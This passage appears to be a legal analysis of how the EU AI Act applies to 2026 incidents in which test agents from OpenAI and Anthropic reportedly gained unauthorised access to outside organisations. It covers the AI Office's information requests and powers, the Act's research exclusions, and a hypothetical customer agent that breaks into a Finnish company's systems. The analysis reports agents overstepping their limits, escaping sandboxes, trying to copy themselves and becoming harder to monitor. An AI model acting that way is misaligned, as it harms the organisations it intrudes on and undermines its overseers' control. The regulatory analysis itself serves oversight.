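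The authorities could still apply different standards in practice, for example on the exception to the AI notice for professional developers' tools. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission interprets this exception narrowly, and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, will probably do the same when it examines Claude Code. A national authority could interpret the exception more broadly and accept Kiro without a notice. Anthropic could challenge a decision against it before the Court of Justice, but a lenient decision about Kiro might never reach a court, because Amazon would have no reason to appeal.

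## The AI Office's 2026 inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to outside organisations without permission. The European Commission has since asked both companies for information and may open formal proceedings. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply to testing.

### From informal talks to formal requests

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only deal with providers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the incidents. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and propose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement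 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that week that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she did not name them.

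On 9 October, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed the requests' subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

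The three subjects cover the following:

- Security includes whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model.
- External evaluation includes how much access outside testers get and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside.
- Monitoring covers how developers keep track of a model's use after release, which includes its use in customers' agents.

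In a further round of questions, the AI Office asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's account of these questions.

By early December, both companies had replied. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

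### What the Commission has confirmed about the recipients

Virkkunen did not name any companies in Dublin, but she had already said in an interview with the German news agency dpa that the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported her remarks. The Commission had previously confirmed requests to more than 30 companies without naming them. Euractiv describes those requests as questions about copyright, so receiving one did not mean that a company had had a security incident.

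Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) went further, reporting that the Commission was investigating both companies over the incidents. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have publicly confirmed the voluntary handover or the AI Office's finding. "Investigating" is fair in everyday language, but no formal proceedings had begun.

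### What the AI Office can do next

The AI Office made the requests under Article 91 of the Act, the mildest of the Commission's formal powers over model providers. The Office exercises these powers on the Commission's behalf.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a provider's documentation and other information | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
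| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an API or other technical means | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

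Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to either a simple request or one made by formal decision, but it can fine a company for not answering only if the request was made by decision. The AI Act's Article 91 does not make this distinction, and its Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request is "finable on its own". Euractiv says the Commission sends a second request before a company risks a fine for not answering. These accounts can both be true, since the Commission may choose to send a reminder even if the Act doesn't require one.

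If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it will follow a procedural regulation that has been in force since 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists the regulation's subjects, which include access to the case file and written replies to preliminary findings. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the Act.

The AI Office could also evaluate the models first. An alert from the Scientific Panel can start an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to use all of these powers where necessary. They also ask it to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare.

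An evaluation would only partly solve that problem. The AI Office could test whether a model tends to leave its assigned environment, but it would need logs and internal records to find out how well a company had secured a particular test in July. Articles 91 to 93 let the AI Office ask for these but do not mention searching offices. Its inspection powers under the 2026 amendment concern AI systems, such as a developer's own agent on the market.

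### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This would probably cover a model that a university trains to study deception and never offers to anyone else, but it would not cover a model that a company intends to sell, even if the company's researchers learn a lot from testing it.

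Article 2(8) is broader and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. Their argument has good support in the text. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion, and according to Recital 97, a provider's duties for a model apply once it is on the market.

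The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act uses the phrase to mean a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose, to collect data. An agent reaching real organisations by accident is not such a trial.

#### Duties that begin during development

The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release or use. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model before its first release and take measures throughout its life. Under Recital 115, they should report any serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". Article 92 allows the AI Office to discuss internal testing with a provider before requesting access to a model. Bloomberg's sources seem to rely on this argument, since they told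 Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

These provisions would make little sense if the Commission could never examine what happened before release, but they do not have to mean that every duty applies from the first day of training. A developer might take on the duties only when it releases the model, and then have to show that it assessed the risks properly during development. On this reading, if a developer tested a model carelessly in July and released it in September, the AI Office could examine the July tests, but there would be no breach if the developer never released the model.

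This reading fits both sets of provisions better than either extreme, though it does not go as far as the Commission's position that the duties on advanced models start with the large pre-training run. A drawback is that a dangerous model could cause harm before its developer had any duty under the Act to prevent it. Other laws, such as those on computer crime and civil liability, would still apply.

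#### Models that are already on the market

The Commission has a stronger case if the agent under test ran on a model that was already on sale in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes testing only before release, so the developer would have its Article 55 duties for that model even if the surrounding software was still experimental. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, which she describes as a flagship. If Sol was available in the EU at the time, the testing exclusion would give OpenAI little protection for that model.

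The Commission treats everything from the same pre-training run as one model, so a new test version could count as already on the market if an earlier version from that run had been placed there. A model from a new pre-training run would be a new model, and the exclusion could apply to it.

The same rule can also help a developer. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the duties might not yet apply to a test version that belongs to one of those models. Whether they apply depends on facts that outsiders may not have, such as which pre-training run produced the version.

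#### What would the breach be?

Even if the Act applies, an intrusion does not automatically breach it, because Article 55 does not require developers to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The Commission would have to show that a company's risk assessment or safeguards were inadequate. To impose a fine, it would also have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

A few intrusions might not have a systemic effect, but they could still be evidence of a systemic risk, because the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists both loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address. The duty to protect a model's cybersecurity is a less natural basis for the inquiries, because it mainly concerns threats to the model, such as theft, and here the model was a threat to others. The two duties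 overlap in practice, since the Code of Practice lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) among the protections against models that try to copy themselves.

Timing could also cause difficulty, because both companies disclosed their incidents in July, before Article 101 took effect on 2 August. They could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for earlier conduct because EU law prohibits retroactive penalties. The Commission could reply that the duties themselves had applied since 2025, or rely on failures that continued into August. A misleading answer to one of the requests would be a new breach, so the problem would not arise.

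The requests are easier to justify legally than a fine would be. Even if the tests themselves were excluded, they may have revealed something about models the companies already sell. The AI Office can ask about that to assess whether the companies have met their duties for those models.

### Agents that a developer uses internally

Developers also use agents for ordinary work, such as writing code. The Code's monitoring rule covers these agents too if the model is already on the market. It is less clear whether the rule applies when employees use an agent built on an unreleased model.

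Under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. If Company A gives such an agent to engineers in its Paris office, it has arguably put the agent into service in the EU. The model inside would then also count as on the market under Recital 97. This argument fails if only engineers in California use the agent. The distinction is odd, because an agent can reach a European company's network from either place.

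The Commission's guidelines offer another route by adopting the recital's test of whether an internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. An agent that keeps A's customer service running could meet this test, but one that tidies up an experimental program probably would not.

The exclusion for "development activity" covers A's next model while it is in training, but an agent helping to train that model is already in use. A might argue that the agent's work is also part of development. Use and development are hard to separate in practice, because engineers who use an unreleased agent every day are also testing it. Article 2(6) could help A if it built the agent solely for scientific research, though a company that plans to sell the same agent later could hardly claim this.

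Internal use matters more as developers become more cautious about releasing models. Virkkunen told dpa that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. On the narrow reading of the Act, a model kept off the market would fall outside Article 55 even if the company's own staff kept using it. Recital 97 supports a broader reading for models with systemic risk, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

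### The same intrusion by a customer's agent

Suppose instead that A and B are unrelated companies, and B has released a coding agent that is not high-risk and is built on A's model. The model has systemic risk and is available through A's API. While working for a client in Finland, the agent gains access to another Finnish company's systems without permission and without being told to.

Article 2(8) no longer applies, because both the agent and the model are on the market. The intrusion is the same, but this time four bodies are involved in the response.

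| | What it has to do or can do | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| B, the agent's provider | No duty under the AI Act to report the intrusion or repair the agent | Whether another law requires a report |
| A, the model's provider | Report a serious incident once it learns that its model was involved; reassess the model if necessary | Whether the intrusion is serious enough, and how A would find out |
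| Finnish authority | Evaluate the agent if it has sufficient reason to think that the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Whether it could order B to change an agent that breaks no rule |
| AI Office | Can question A and evaluate the model | How it would get B's records |

#### The customer

None of B's duties under the Act concern break-ins, because its product is an ordinary coding agent. Other laws may require more of B, and the victim may have a claim against it. B would also want to fix the agent quickly for commercial reasons, and A's terms of use may require it to.

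If B thinks the model caused the intrusion, it can complain about A through the AI Office's new channel for downstream providers, which EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes. If A had seen the same behaviour in its own tests and not told B, B could argue that Article 53 required disclosure, and A could reply that Annex XII does not list test results. The Act leaves room for both arguments, but A's would look weak if the behaviour was serious and A had already warned its own agent team about it.

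#### The model provider

A's duties are much clearer than in the testing case because its model is on the market. It must report the intrusion if it was a serious incident. A break-in at a large company would probably qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but brief access to an unimportant test server might not.

A's earlier test incident would also count against it, because a developer that has seen its own agents enter outside organisations can hardly call the same behaviour by a customer's agent unforeseeable. A would have to explain why it considered the model safe enough to offer through an API and what it did to reduce the risk. If the cause was B's decision to give the agent unlimited network access, A might have a good answer, but it would still have to consider whether other customers were likely to make the same decision.

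#### The Finnish authority and the AI Office

The Finnish authority supervises B because B did not make the model. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the agent presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the agent complies with the Act. A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is enough, and access to personal data could affect a fundamental right. The case for an evaluation would be weaker if a break-in exposed only source code.

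The evaluation might then find that B had done everything the Act required. Article 82 lets an authority demand action against a compliant system that is still dangerous, but only if the system is high-risk. For B's coding agent, the authority might have to look for a power in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, and it is uncertain whether that regulation would cover this kind of harm. The police could investigate the intrusion as a crime, but the lack of human intent would make prosecution difficult.

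The AI Office has strong powers over A, but B or its client probably holds the best record of what the agent did. Article 91 applies to providers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office cannot use it to question B. It would need the Finnish authority to obtain B's records and share them, and the Finnish authority would need the AI Office to find out whether A knew about the behaviour.

If B had still been testing its agent when the intrusion happened, Article 2(8) would exclude that testing from the Act. A's duties for the model would not change, because A had already put it on the market.
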